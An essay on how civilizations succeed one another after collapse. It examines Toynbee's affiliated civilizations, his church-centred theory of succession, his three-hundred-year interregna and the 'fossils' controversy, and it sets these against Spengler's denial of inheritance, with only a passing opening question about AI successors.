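# How civilizations succeed one another after collapse: Toynbee's affiliated civilizations, Spengler's denial of inheritance, and the question of an AI successor

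## Civilizations, collapse and what can count as a successor

The western half of the Roman Empire broke up in the fifth century AD. Within about three centuries a new society had formed on part of its former territory, in what are now France, western Germany, northern Italy and England. One of its kings took the title of Roman Emperor, its clergy wrote in Latin, and its later scholars treated Greece and Rome as their own past. Other civilizations have ended with no such heir, or with an heir whose claim is hard to judge. Historians disagree about what it means for one civilization to succeed another, and some doubt that a civilization can have an ancestor at all. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently asked whether machines that replaced humanity could similarly be its heirs.

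### Toynbee and Spengler

In *A Study of History* (twelve volumes, 1934 to 1961), the English historian Arnold Toynbee tried to explain how civilizations arise, grow, break down and disintegrate. According to Time's *Vision of God's Creation*, the work began as a list of topics on half a sheet of paper and grew to three million words. Toynbee identified twenty-one civilizations, from Egypt and Sumer to the modern West, and proposed to compare them as specimens of one species, much as anthropologists were doing with small tribal societies. He conceded that twenty-one cases were inconveniently few for finding laws. By his count, fifteen of the twenty-one were linked to an earlier civilization. He called the later society "affiliated" to the earlier one and compared the link to that between child and parent, a simile he described as "convenient though imperfect".

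Oswald Spengler, a German schoolteacher with no academic standing, had published his own comparison of civilizations, *The Decline of the West*, more than a decade earlier (two volumes, 1918 and 1922; English translation from 1926). He argued that every great culture passes through a fixed series of stages, as an organism passes through youth, maturity and old age. He therefore used the decline of ancient Greece and Rome to describe a phase of several centuries that the West, in his view, was just entering. He had chosen the title in 1912 and finished a manuscript by the outbreak of war in 1914, so the book was not a reaction to Germany's defeat, though the defeat helped to sell it.

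Spengler used "Culture" for what Toynbee called a civilization. He reserved "Civilization" for the last stage of every Culture, which he called its "inevitable destiny".

Spengler and Toynbee both rejected the usual division of history into ancient, medieval and modern. Spengler called it "Ptolemaic" because it has China, India and Egypt circle western Europe, as the planets circle the earth in Ptolemy's astronomy. Toynbee compared it to a book of world geography that covers only Europe and the Mediterranean. If history is one story, the Middle Ages are its next chapter and there is nothing to inherit, but if the Greco-Roman world and the West are two civilizations, the passage from one to the other needs explaining.

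In the summer of 1920 the historian Lewis Namier brought Toynbee the first volume of Spengler's book. Toynbee wondered whether Spengler had already made his own inquiry unnecessary, but decided to continue it. The two ended up disagreeing strongly about inheritance between civilizations, which Spengler thought impossible.

### Why a nation is too small a unit

Toynbee used "civilization" to mean the smallest society whose history a reader can understand without constant reference to a larger one. He arrived at this definition by asking whether a nation's history could be understood on its own. He tested Great Britain because he thought no modern European state had a better claim to a self-contained history, so if Britain failed, the others would too.

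Toynbee divided English history into seven chapters and looked for the cause of each. The conversion to Christianity, which began in the last years of the sixth century, brought half a dozen separate barbarian communities into a wider Christian society. Feudalism grew quickly from the eleventh century because of Scandinavian invasions, which had a similar effect in France. The Renaissance came from northern Italy, where its art, scholarship and statecraft had developed for some two centuries before they crossed the Alps around 1475. The Reformation was a movement of north-western Europe as a whole. England came late to overseas expansion and had to compete with powers already engaged in it. On parliamentary government, Toynbee relied on the historian Lord Acton, who held that the Bourbon kings in France and the Stuarts in England "obeyed the same law though with different results". On the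 Industrial Revolution, he relied on J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who traced its start in England chiefly to the country's position on the Atlantic and in the European balance of power.

None of the seven chapters, then, has a purely English explanation. Toynbee's account of how the parts relate to the whole is easier to see in his Greek example. Between 725 and 325 BC the Greek city states all faced a population that was outgrowing its food supply. Corinth and Chalcis sent colonists abroad. Sparta conquered its Greek neighbours and had to turn itself into a military camp to hold them down. Athens grew crops and made goods for export, then gave a share of political power to the classes that this trade had created. Excavations by British archaeologists show that life in Sparta looked much like life in other Greek cities until about the middle of the sixth century BC. This suggests that Sparta's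 peculiar way of life did not come from some innate Spartan quality, though a historian who studied Sparta alone might think so. The differences came from different answers to a common problem, which a historian can see only by studying Greek society as a whole.

To find where the larger society stops, Toynbee asked how far each cause reached. Acton's "law" did not hold for the Romanovs in Russia, the Ottomans in Turkey or the Manchus in China, so he placed a frontier there. He then separated three planes of social life. When he wrote, the society that included Britain covered the whole world economically and very nearly the whole world politically. Culturally, it included only the Catholic and Protestant peoples of western Europe, America and the South Seas. He drew the boundary on the cultural plane and found four other living societies outside it: the Orthodox Christian, the Islamic, the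 Hindu and the Far Eastern.

This half of the argument is weaker. Toynbee's own explanation of the Industrial Revolution needs tropical Africa, America, Russia, India and the Far East, so on the economic plane the West fails the same test as Britain. It passes only because he gives culture priority, arguing that techniques travel easily while a poet or a saint very rarely inspires people in another society as he inspires his own. Even if we accept this reason, the unit depends on which plane we choose, and historians who deny that civilizations are units at all raise objections of this kind.

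A small tribal society may also be intelligible on its own, so self-sufficiency is not enough to make a society a civilization. Toynbee distinguished the two by whom people imitate. In tribal societies as observers have known them, people imitate their elders and dead ancestors, and custom rules, whereas in a civilization they imitate living innovators, and the society changes. He accepted that tribal societies must once have been changing too.

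### Collapse and what can follow it

In a widely quoted definition from 1988, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter described collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity" (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*). Sabin Roman's *Theories and Models* (2023) lists the usual features of a complex society: social ranks, specialised occupations, central control by elites, and regulation of behaviour, for example through the rule of law. The University of British Columbia's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* objects that this type of definition includes the break-up of the colonial empires in the twentieth century, which most people would celebrate. It defines collapse as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet its people's basic needs.

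The objection is fair, but a definition based on basic needs alone would leave out losses that matter a great deal to any heir, such as literacy or building skills. For questions of succession, it is better to combine the two and define collapse as a rapid and lasting loss of political order, population, trade and specialised skills across a whole society.

A collapse in this sense need not coincide with the end of a civilization. Toynbee thought that the Greco-Roman world had injured itself beyond recovery centuries before any barbarian army broke through, and that the Roman Empire only arrested the decline for a time. A state can also fall without taking its civilization with it. At least four things can follow a collapse:

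- The same civilization recovers. In India, on Toynbee's account, the Gupta Empire (about AD 375 to 475) resumed a pattern of life that the Maurya Empire had established in the fourth century BC and that Greek invaders later interrupted.
- The civilization lingers as an "epilogue", Toynbee's word for a long last phase in which it creates nothing new and nothing replaces it. His example is Egypt from the sixteenth century BC until the fifth century AD.
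- An affiliated successor arises, as the medieval West did after Rome.
- An unrelated society takes over the ground. Spanish conquerors under Francisco Pizarro destroyed the Inca Empire in Peru in the 1530s and ruled in its place.

The borders between these outcomes are not sharp, so any list of successors depends on where its compiler draws the line. In Egypt, a dynasty from Thebes drove out the foreign Hyksos rulers and restored the old state. Toynbee called what followed an epilogue because he saw no creative life in it, and he cited as proof the pharaoh Ikhnaton's failure to give the country a new religion and a new art. Another historian could judge the same two thousand years a recovery. Toynbee was also unsure whether Babylonia was a separate civilization or an epilogue to the Sumerian one, because its institutions so closely resembled Sumer's, and he gave it "the benefit of the doubt".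 He admitted too that a few of his fifteen affiliated societies had such loose ties to their predecessors that the family metaphor might overstate the connection.

### From the late Roman Empire to Charlemagne

Toynbee built his model on the Roman case. He called the gap between the old civilization and the new one an interregnum and dated it to roughly AD 375 to 675. The dates below combine his with a few standard textbook ones.

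| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 218–201 BC | Rome's war with Hannibal. Toynbee traces the decline of the Greco-Roman world back at least this far. |
| 31 BC | The battle of Actium leaves the future emperor Augustus in control of the Roman world. |
| c. AD 375 | The interregnum begins, in Toynbee's dating. Germanic and other peoples from beyond the frontier set up kingdoms on Roman land in the following generations. |
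| 410 | The Visigoths sack Rome. |
| 476 | The commander Odoacer deposes the emperor Romulus Augustulus in Italy. Emperors continue to rule from Constantinople until 1453. |
| 597 | A mission from Rome under Augustine begins to convert the English. |
| 664 | The Synod of Whitby decides for Roman over Irish church practice in northern England. |
| c. 675 | The interregnum ends, in Toynbee's dating, and Western history begins. |
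| c. 775 | The new society covers little more than Charlemagne's lands and the English kingdoms. |
| 800 | The pope crowns Charlemagne emperor in Rome. |
| 843 | The Treaty of Verdun divides Charlemagne's empire among his three grandsons. |

The treaty of 843 gave Lothaire, Charlemagne's eldest grandson, a long strip of land from the mouth of the Rhine to central Italy, so that he could hold both of his grandfather's capitals, Aachen and Rome. Toynbee pointed out that the line from Rome over the Alps to Aachen, and on to the Roman wall in Britain, had been one of the main defences of the Roman Empire. The new society used this old frontier as a base from which to expand on both sides. A feature can therefore pass from one civilization to another and serve a different purpose there, and anyone who wants to measure inheritance has to decide whether to count such cases.

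Three hundred years is also about twelve generations, too long for living memory. Whatever reached Charlemagne's court from the Roman world needed a carrier, such as people, an institution, texts, a language, laws or a craft handed from master to pupil.

### Where the positions part

Toynbee and Spengler both held that civilizations are real units with beginnings and ends, but many historians disagree. If those historians are right, no civilization can be affiliated to an earlier one, and there are only separate histories of law, language, religion and trade, some of which broke off around 500 while others continued. Such a historian can accept a great deal of continuity across the fall of Rome, perhaps more than Toynbee did, and still reject affiliation altogether.

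Scholars who accept civilizations as units of study disagree about whether anything essential passes from a collapsed civilization to a later one. They agree that manuscripts, roads and church buildings survived the fall of Rome, but what would count as essential is harder to settle. Toynbee set a high standard, writing that civilizations are not built of sewing machines, tobacco and rifles, "nor even of alphabets and numerals". By that standard, the survival of the Latin alphabet in every monastery in Europe would not by itself have made the West an heir of Rome. Spengler set a higher standard still and denied that anything had ever met it.

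Historians also disagree about what carries a civilization's inheritance to its successor. Toynbee's candidate was the Christian Church, which formed inside the Roman Empire and outlived it. He gave the barbarian kingdoms very little credit. Nineteenth-century historians such as E. A. Freeman had given them much more, tracing parliamentary government to the assemblies of the Germanic tribes. Toynbee replied that any such assemblies were of a kind found among early peoples nearly everywhere and had disappeared many centuries before parliaments developed.

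Affiliation in Toynbee's sense is a relation between societies, and people can enter it by conversion as well as by birth, so the members of a successor society need not all descend from members of the old one. Toynbee rejected the idea that inborn qualities of race explain social progress. His Western civilization included Franks and Anglo-Saxons whose forebears had lived outside the Roman frontier, and who became Rome's heirs by joining its Church. But every convert in his examples was human, and the new peoples lived among descendants of the old, so his cases don't show whether a society with no human members could be affiliated to a human one.

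## Toynbee's case: a new civilization grows out of the old one's religion

Toynbee generalized from the case of the Franks, who became Rome's heirs by joining its Church. He argued that ruling classes ruin their own civilizations, the people they have alienated turn to a new religion, and a new civilization later takes shape inside that religion's organisation. He set this out in the first six volumes of *A Study of History*. D. C. Somervell condensed these into a single volume in 1946, and Toynbee revised the condensed text.

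### How a ruling class loses its following

Toynbee held that a civilization grows as long as a creative minority solves its problems and the majority willingly imitates that minority. It breaks down when the minority runs out of answers, the majority stops imitating it, and the society loses its unity. The minority then keeps its position by force, becoming what Toynbee called a "dominant minority". He compared it to a piper who has lost his skill and turns drill sergeant, which drives followers who had merely fallen out of step to rebel.

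Toynbee called the people who withdraw their loyalty a proletariat, by which he meant any group that is "in but not of" a society, rather than industrial workers. The internal proletariat lives inside the frontiers, as the slaves and conquered peoples of the Roman Empire did. The external proletariat is the barbarians beyond the frontiers, who now resist being absorbed.

This idea also explains how Toynbee divided his twenty-one civilizations. Six of them arose directly from tribal life: the Egyptian, the Sumerian, the Minoan in Crete, the ancient Chinese, the Mayan and the Andean. He thought most of these began when people responded to a hard natural environment, for example by draining the swamps of the lower Nile or by taking to the sea and settling Crete. In the other fifteen, the main difficulty was human. A ruling class had stopped leading and become oppressive, and people responded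 by breaking away and creating a new civilization. So in Toynbee's theory, affiliation starts with a revolt against the parent civilization, and the successor receives its inheritance through the people who broke away.

### The signs of affiliation

To find other parents and children, Toynbee took the Roman case, listed what lay between the Greco-Roman world (he called it "Hellenic") and the West, and looked for the same features elsewhere. In rough order of time they are:

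1. **A time of troubles.** Wars and revolutions wear a society out, and it stops creating. The Hellenic one includes the war with Hannibal.
2. **A universal state.** One empire unites the whole civilization in its last phase. The Roman Empire stands out because many separate states preceded it and many separate states followed it.
3. **A universal church.** A religion spreads among the internal proletariat and outlives the empire. After the war with Hannibal, landowners brought slaves from the East to work devastated land in Italy. The slaves brought their religions, and members of an upper class that had failed to save their society in this world became receptive to promises of salvation in another.
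4. **Barbarian migrations.** Toynbee used the German word *Völkerwanderung*, the wandering of peoples. He argued that when a frontier between a more and a less civilized society stops advancing, the balance slowly tips towards the less civilized side. Rome had stopped at the Rhine under Augustus.
5. **An interregnum.** The church and the short-lived barbarian kingdoms fill the gap before the new society appears.
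6. **A shift of homeland.** The new society's centre lies away from the old one's, as the Roman frontier became the core of the West.

Toynbee thought the Church was the most important of these features because it produced the new civilization. He called the Roman Empire and the barbarian migrations "tokens" of affiliation, which help a historian recognise that one civilization has descended from another but did not produce the new one. The Church survived the Empire's fall, he argued, because it gave people leadership and won their loyalty when the Empire no longer could.

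Most of the barbarian kingdoms perished before the interregnum ended. Roman counter-attacks destroyed the Vandals and the Ostrogoths, and the Arabs finished off the Visigoths. Toynbee found that only two, Frankish Austrasia, which became Charlemagne's, and Alfred's Wessex, had direct descendants among modern European states. The Church, unlike the Empire and the barbarian kingdoms, therefore belonged to the future as well as the past.

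This reasoning identifies causes by what survived. The Church meets that test very well, but so does Austrasia, the Frankish kingdom whose lands made up most of the new society in 775. Toynbee also says that the new society arose on the frontier where the Church met the barbarians, which gives both a part in its origin. We could accept everything he says about the Church and still call Austrasia a joint cause.

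### Other families, other churches

Toynbee then worked backwards from the living civilizations and their parents, looking for the same signs. The table gives his results from the 1946 abridgement.

| Earlier civilization | Successors | Universal state | Church linking them | Incoming peoples | Interregnum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellenic | Western; Orthodox Christian; Orthodox Russian | Roman Empire | Christianity | Germans, Slavs, Huns and others | AD 375–675 |
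| Syriac (ancient Syria and its neighbours) | Iranic; Arabic | Abbasid Caliphate, resuming the Persian Empire | Islam | Turks, Mongols, Berbers, Arab nomads | AD 975–1275 |
| Indic (ancient India) | Hindu | Gupta Empire, resuming the Maurya Empire | Hinduism | Huns | AD 475–775 |
| Sinic (ancient China) | Far Eastern in China; Far Eastern in Korea and Japan | Qin and Han Empire | Mahayana Buddhism | Steppe nomads | Begins before AD 200; no end date |
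| Minoan | Hellenic; Syriac | Sea empire of Crete | None certain | Achaeans, Dorians and others | 1425–1125 BC |
| Sumeric | Indic; Hittite; Babylonic | Empire of Sumer and Akkad | None | Aryas, Kassites and others | After Hammurabi; no dates |
| Mayan | Yucatec; Mexic | None named | None | None named | After the seventh century AD; no dates |

The Islamic case took Toynbee the most work. He found a universal state, the Abbasid Caliphate of Baghdad, but no time of troubles just before it. There was instead an earlier caliphate at Damascus and, before that, a thousand years of Greek and Roman intrusion that began with Alexander the Great. He then noticed that the Abbasid Caliphate covered nearly the same territory as the Persian Empire, which Alexander had destroyed, and had a similar administration. He concluded that the Caliphate had resumed the interrupted Persian Empire. He did find a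 time of troubles before the Persian Empire, in the wars of Assyria. Before those wars he found a society in Syria in the days of King Solomon that already had the alphabet, and he named it "Syriac".

Toynbee did the same for India. The kind of time of troubles he expected did not come just before the Gupta Empire, but a Greek invasion in 183–182 BC had begun a long interruption, and before that came the Maurya Empire and the wars of the Buddha's lifetime.

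The parallels between the Persian and Abbasid empires may be real, but Toynbee allowed a pause of about a thousand years in the Syriac case. A historian who allows gaps that long will usually find a missing sign, so finding one is weaker evidence for the pattern than it looks.

The shift of homeland is the least regular of the signs. The Western and Orthodox societies moved far from the Greek and Roman centres, as did the Iranic society, which stretched from Anatolia to India, from Syria. The Arabic society hardly moved. Hindu society arose in almost the same place as its predecessor, and the Far Eastern society included the whole of the old Chinese homeland. Toynbee still held that successor civilizations do their most striking early work on new ground.

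A shared church does not determine how many successors there will be, or what divides them. The Western and Orthodox societies separated as their common Church split, beginning with a dispute over religious images in the eighth century and ending with the break of 1054. The Western Church came under an independent papacy, while the Eastern Church became a department of the Byzantine state. The Iranic and Arabic societies were divided by language rather than religion. Persian became the language of culture in the first, and Arabic remained so in the second. The Ottoman conquest of Egypt in 1517 joined the two societies.

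### What the counts show

A church links eight of the fifteen successors in the table to their predecessors: three through Christianity, two through Islam, one through Hinduism and two through Mahayana Buddhism. Toynbee called such a link the cause of affiliation, but the other seven affiliated societies do not have one.

Even this figure depends on how Toynbee divided the civilizations. He first counted nineteen, then reached twenty-one by separating Russia from the rest of Orthodox Christendom, and Korea and Japan from China, a step he called "probably desirable". Without these divisions, six of the thirteen affiliated societies grew out of a church. Arguably, we should also count religions rather than successors, since three societies produced by one church are not three independent pieces of evidence. That would leave four cases.

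The longest chains of descent Toynbee found had three civilizations, such as the Minoan, the Hellenic and the Western. Christianity, Islam and Hinduism each link the second civilization in a chain to the third, but Mahayana Buddhism links a first, ancient China, to a second. All four religions, however, rose to dominance within about a thousand years of one another. Something in that period, such as large empires with safe roads, may have helped religions of this kind spread and outlast states. If so, the pattern may not hold for other periods.

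Some of the churches grew out of a foreign religion rather than the dying society's own. Toynbee's table of "higher religions", at the end of the abridgement, gives the origin of each. Islam and Hinduism were native to the societies in which they arose. Christianity came to the Greco-Roman world from Syria, and Mahayana Buddhism came to China from India, through provinces in Central Asia that the Han Empire took from rulers who already followed it. In these two cases, the old society supplied the alienated people who adopted the religion and the conditions that had alienated them.

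The same table lists seven higher religions in the Hellenic world: Christianity, Mithraism, Manichaeism, Mahayana Buddhism, Neoplatonism, and the worship of Isis and of Cybele. Only Christianity became the basis of a new civilization on Greco-Roman ground. Toynbee's theory explains why such religions appeared in a declining society, but it does much less to explain which of them would succeed. A historian who knows the outcome can always find reasons for it.

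### The three-hundred-year gaps

Toynbee gave both a beginning and an end for four interregna: AD 375 to 675, AD 475 to 775, AD 975 to 1275 and 1425 to 1125 BC. Each is exactly three hundred years long.

He marked these dates as approximate, and rounding to the nearest quarter-century will produce some coincidences. But four out of four is hard to attribute to chance, and his other dates look similarly regular. He divided Western history into four-hundred-year periods, from 675 to 1075, 1075 to 1475 and 1475 to 1875.

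Toynbee's dates for the Cretan interregnum fit the events only loosely. He wrote that scholars put the destruction of the palace at Knossos at about 1400 BC, and that Egyptian records put the last great wave of migrants between 1230 and 1190 BC. From these he concluded that we "may thus take" 1425 to 1125 BC as the interregnum. That period begins twenty-five years before the earlier event and ends sixty-five years after the later one, and he named no event at either limit. For Egypt he relied on the dates of dynasties instead. The universal state broke down in 1788 BC and the pharaohs of Thebes restored it in the sixteenth century, a gap of between 188 and 287 years.

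Toynbee's earlier dates did not include these gaps. In an essay on ancient Greece in *History*, Toynbee (1921) dated the Minoan civilization to roughly 4000 to 1100 BC and the Greco-Roman one from the eleventh century BC to the seventh century AD. On those dates, the Greco-Roman civilization begins as soon as the Minoan ends and lasts until about the time when he later said that Western history began. By 1934 he had placed three centuries between the Minoan and Greco-Roman civilizations, and another three between the Greco-Roman and the Western.

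Toynbee most likely settled on a standard length and fitted it to each case. Recovery after a collapse may well take centuries, but his dates are not evidence of how long it takes or that the time is regular.

### Greece as a "parricide"

Minoan Crete and classical Greece are the hardest case for the theory, because Greece is the parent in the theory's leading example. Toynbee found most of the expected signs. Greek tradition remembered a sea empire under King Minos, and archaeologists had uncovered the palaces at Knossos and Phaistos. The *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* preserved a much altered memory of the migrations that followed.

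Toynbee found no church linking the Minoan world to the Greek one. In his view, the gods of Olympus were not at all Minoan and resembled the barbarians who overran that world. Zeus is a warlord who seizes the throne from his father Cronos and divides the spoils, giving the sea and the earth to his brothers and keeping the sky. Toynbee compared this religion with the worship of Odin and Thor, which came from invaders rather than from an empire's alienated subjects.

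Toynbee still looked for traces of a lost Minoan church. Arthur Evans, who excavated Knossos, had described the Cretan religion as largely the worship of one goddess, who guarded her followers after death. In Greek legend, there was also a Zeus in Crete who arrives as a baby and later dies, unlike the Zeus of Olympus. Toynbee asked whether some of this had survived in the Mysteries of Eleusis, secret rites near Athens, and in Orphism, a religious movement concerned with the fate of the soul.

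To make the idea plausible, he imagined that the Vikings had conquered Christian Europe without converting. People might have celebrated the Mass in secret for centuries under rulers who worshipped the Norse gods. When people were no longer satisfied by those gods, a religious genius might have rediscovered the old rite and combined it with newer barbarian ones. By this analogy, Greeks dissatisfied with the Olympian gods had returned to the hidden religion of Crete.

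Toynbee admitted that this was speculation. Nobody could read the Cretan script when he wrote, so the argument rested on pictures, legends and Evans's interpretation of them. He also saw that it would not prove affiliation even if true. A religion needs reviving only if it has been destroyed, and the only people who could have destroyed this one were the barbarians whose gods the Greeks adopted. He concluded that Greece could not claim Crete as a parent without "proclaiming itself a parricide".

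He nevertheless kept Greece among his fifteen affiliated societies, as a loose case. If affiliation strictly requires a church as its cause, Greece does not qualify. Neither does the Syriac society, which he said stood in the same relation to Crete, "neither more nor less", nor ancient India, because he thought the religion of the Vedas, its oldest scriptures, had also come from invading barbarians. These three societies were the parents of the West, Islam and Hindu society, respectively. They would then have no parents of their own, and affiliation would have happened only once in any line of descent.

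### Egypt, without parent or child

Toynbee thought Egypt had a religion that could have founded a successor civilization. He thought Egyptian civilization peaked under the Fourth Dynasty, which built the Great Pyramids, and declined from about 2424 BC. A time of troubles followed, and about 2070 BC a dynasty from Thebes founded a universal state. Two religions competed throughout. Priests at Heliopolis ran the cult of the sun god Re, who could raise the dead to the sky, but only for a price that soon restricted this to the pharaoh and people he favoured. Ordinary Egyptians worshipped Osiris, who offered everyone a dimmer afterlife in the underworld.

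The priests of Heliopolis tried to contain Osiris by making him a lesser partner of Re. According to Toynbee, the plan backfired because Osiris took over the ritual that carried the dead to the sky and opened it to the mass of the people. Osiris now judged every soul by how it had lived, and the Book of the Dead is the written guide to this new afterlife. Toynbee saw in the worship of Osiris the beginnings of a universal church, created by an internal proletariat as Christianity later was.

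When the universal state broke down after 1788 BC and the foreign Hyksos invaded, Toynbee therefore expected the religion of Osiris to convert them, as the Church converted the barbarians in Europe, but it did not. He argued that Egyptians hated the Hyksos so much that followers of Osiris joined the official priesthood to drive them out. The restored state then absorbed the popular religion and debased it, and people could again buy immortality, now for the price of a few texts on a papyrus roll. He called the result "a kind of social concrete" that took two thousand years to crumble.

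If Toynbee is right, a religion of the alienated is not enough to produce a successor. It must also win over the newcomers, and it probably has to stay independent of the old state while doing so. Egypt also fits his general idea that the Church mattered because it could take in outsiders. His argument is weakest on motive, because he gives no evidence that followers of Osiris refused to convert the Hyksos out of hatred. He also gives no evidence that converting them would have led to a new civilization.

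Toynbee himself pointed out that the Egyptian case also exposes a problem in his method. He usually started from the end of a civilization and worked back until he met a universal state followed by a barbarian invasion, which he took to be the end of an earlier civilization. Working back from the fifth century AD, he would have met the Hyksos and, before them, the Theban empire, and would have concluded that there was an earlier society, which he suggested calling "Nilotic". Egypt would then have counted as two civilizations, a parent and its child. He rejected this result because, looking forward from the Hyksos, he found a deliberate restoration of the old society and no new one. That judgement seems sensible, but it means that all the signs of affiliation can be present where there was none.

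### Babylonia, too much like its parent

Babylonia was hard to classify for the opposite reason from Greece. Its institutions stayed so close to those of Sumer that Toynbee could not decide whether it was a successor or an epilogue. They stayed that close from the breakup of the empire of Sumer and Akkad until Babylonia passed into the Persian Empire. In that time the Kassites, invaders from Iran, ruled the country for about six centuries, and Babylonia later fought a ruinous hundred years' war with Assyria, which it outlived by some seventy years.

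Greece seemed too unlike Crete to be its heir, and Babylonia seemed too like Sumer to be a separate heir. An affiliated civilization must therefore differ from its predecessor, but only up to a point, and Toynbee never said how much difference is required. The nearby Hittites fell somewhere in between. They seem to have adopted Sumerian divination, but they had their own religion and script.

### The "fossils" and the protest against them

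Some communities outlast their civilization without becoming part of a successor. Toynbee called them "fossils" and named two groups. The first was the Jews, the Parsees (the Zoroastrians of India) and two branches of eastern Christianity, the Monophysites and the Nestorians. The second was the Jains of India and the Buddhists of Tibet, Mongolia, Ceylon, Burma, Siam and Cambodia. He assigned each to a dead society. He considered the Jews and Parsees relics of the Syriac society as it was before the Greeks arrived, whereas Islam was the church that carried that society on to its successors.

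The label caused lasting offence, especially among Jews, because it described a living people as the remains of an extinct one. Maurice Samuel answered with the book *The Professor and the Fossil*. In *Toynbee and His Fossils*, a review of Samuel's book for the Harvard Crimson, Rubin (1956) remarked that specialists tended to find Toynbee superficial in their own fields.

Eliezer Berkovits wrote a longer reply in the 1950s, *Judaism: Fossil or Ferment?*, arguing that if Toynbee was right, there was no moral or spiritual justification for being a Jew. He first complained that the term "fossil" was vague. Toynbee wrote in one place that Jewry only "appeared" to be a fossil and soon afterwards that it was one. Elsewhere he called it debris or, in a phrase Berkovits quoted, "a pulverized social ash".

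Berkovits also thought that the label came from Toynbee's system rather than from any study of Jewish life. In Toynbee's later volumes, a declining society can save only what it puts into spreading a higher religion. On this view, the Jews should have embraced and spread Christianity, but they took up arms instead. Berkovits argued that because the theory allowed no exceptions, it had to class their survival as a kind of death. He added that Toynbee had contradicted himself by describing Judaism as a "social cement" with the astonishing property of holding a scattered community together, since on Toynbee's premises a fossilized religion must have preserved a fossilized people for nineteen centuries.

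This is a strong objection, and Toynbee's own book supports it. In another chapter, he uses the Jews as an example of how groups facing discrimination develop exceptional energy in the occupations left open to them. In his theory, responding to a challenge is the clearest sign that a society is alive. The Jewish Press (2016) further objects that the Jews' return to their land after two thousand years of exile refutes his whole understanding of history. That goes too far, since one exception would not undo the rest of his comparisons, but the return does undermine the word "extinct".

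Toynbee's replies did not really answer the objection. The news agency JTA, in *Toynbee, British Historian, Reiterates His Anti-jewish Views* (1955), reported a letter in which he answered the writer Marie Syrkin. He wrote that he was neither an Arab nor a Jew and so had no personal reason for prejudice in the conflict over Palestine. This addresses a charge of bias but does not defend his classification of Judaism as a fossil. Time later reported a friendlier article by him in a journal of the American Council for Judaism, an anti-Zionist organisation. In it he gave Judaism a pioneering role in developing a religion for the atomic age, which is hard to reconcile with that classification.

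The category may still be useful without the insulting name. A religion can preserve a people and their law and books for two thousand years after the society in which they formed has ended, without a new civilization growing up around them. This kind of survival is different from succession, and Toynbee was wrong to treat it as a lesser form of death.

### Civilizations as the servants of religion

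Toynbee changed his mind about the purpose of churches in a 1940 lecture, which he later published as an essay, *Christianity and Civilization* (1948). The essay compares three views of how Christianity relates to civilization.

Edward Gibbon and the anthropologist James Frazer held that Christianity had helped to destroy the ancient world. Frazer argued, in a work first published in 1906, that Greek and Roman society had rested on citizens who put the community before themselves. He thought Eastern religions taught people to care most about saving their own souls, so they stopped defending the state and even stopped having children. Toynbee answered that the decline came first. Greco-Roman civilization had begun to destroy itself in the fifth century BC, and the later philosophies and religions were consequences of that decline.

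The *Study* also dates the breakdown to the outbreak of the Peloponnesian War between Athens and Sparta in 431 BC. This clears Christianity of causing it, because it came more than four hundred years before Christ. The date also places Plato, Aristotle and the whole of Roman history within the decline, and Toynbee accepted this. He thought that the civic life of the city states destroyed itself when people made an idol of it, and that philosophy arose from that failure.

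On the next view, the Church is a chrysalis, the case in which a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. It preserves the germs of life from one civilization until another can emerge. This is the theory of the *Study*, and Toynbee now called it a "rather patronizing view" that he had held for many years. He tested it by asking whether a church always stands between a parent civilization and its child. He found none between Crete and Greece, between the newly excavated cities of the Indus Valley and the India of the Aryans, or between the Maya and their successors. He also found none before the first civilizations. He concluded that churches of this kind appeared only between the second generation of civilizations and the third, although on his own earlier list Mahayana Buddhism links a first-generation civilization to a second-generation one.

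He therefore proposed the reverse, that civilizations may rise and fall so that religion can advance. He compared religion to a chariot climbing towards heaven, with the repeated downfalls of civilizations as its wheels. In his view, failure brings suffering, which brings spiritual insight. He traced the story of Abraham to the fall of Sumer, Moses to the decline of Egypt, the prophets to the destruction of Israel and Judah, and the Church to the ruin of the Greco-Roman world.

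On this view, the lasting line of descent runs through religion rather than through civilizations. The Greco-Roman world had served its purpose once Christianity existed, and the modern West might be what Toynbee called a "superfluous repetition" of it. If the West also collapsed, no new religion would be needed to link it to a successor. Christianity would survive, Christians would learn from the disaster, and the Church might become the heir of all the other churches and civilizations.

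Toynbee's survey is good evidence against the chrysalis theory as a general law, but it gives no particular support to the theory that replaced it. The missing church between Crete and Greece is as much a problem for a steady advance of religion as for a chain of chrysalises. The claim of a single upward line also depends on ranking religions by how closely they approach Christianity, and a reader who doesn't share Toynbee's faith has little reason to accept that ranking. Islam arose six centuries after Christ and, on Toynbee's own account, served as the church of a third-generation civilization, yet it has no clear place on a line that culminates in Christianity.

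The later volumes of the *Study*, published in 1954, follow this new direction. Lewis Mumford wrote in his review of them that the work had become "a study of the transfigurations of the human soul".

### The revised list of 1961

In his last volume, *Reconsiderations* (1961), Toynbee answered his critics and withdrew a good deal of what he had argued. He conceded that he had relied too heavily on a model drawn from Hellenic history. Time's review, *Toynbee Revisited*, called the book "an astonishing admission of error", though the reviewer thought Toynbee was too hard on himself.

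Toynbee's revised list of civilizations changes most of the pairs in the earlier table. It has thirteen independent civilizations and a new class of fifteen satellites, some with question marks, which take their character from a larger neighbour. It also includes six "abortive" civilizations that stronger neighbours eclipsed. The independent civilizations and satellites total twenty-eight, although the reviewer in The Spectator (1961) counted twenty-nine and found only eight of them in the original list.

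| Civilization | Earlier position | Position in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Western, Orthodox Christian | Successors of the Hellenic | Successors of both the Syriac and the Hellenic |
| Islamic | Successor of the Syriac | Successor of both the Syriac and the Hellenic |
| Syriac | Loose successor of the Minoan | Successor of the Sumero-Akkadian, the Egyptian, the Aegean and the Hittite |
| Hellenic | Loose successor of the Minoan | Successor of the Aegean (the Minoan renamed) |
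| Indic | Successor of the Sumeric | Successor of the Indus |
| Hindu | Successor of the Indic | Late phase of the Indic |
| Far Eastern | Successor of the Sinic | Late phase of the Sinic, with Korea and Japan as satellites |
| Babylonic | Successor or epilogue of the Sumeric | Late phase of the Sumero-Akkadian |
| Hittite | Successor of the Sumeric | Satellite of the Sumero-Akkadian |
| Mexic, Yucatec | Successors of the Mayan | Parts of one Middle American civilization |

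Several parents fit the evidence better than one. Toynbee had already said that the seed of Christianity came from Syria, so the West had received its religion from one society and much else from another, which a scheme with one parent could not show. Egypt, which previously had no descendant, now had one in the Syriac society. He had earlier rejected the idea that the Jews owed their belief in one God to the pharaoh Ikhnaton, but Egypt could count as one of the Syriac society's four parents without it.

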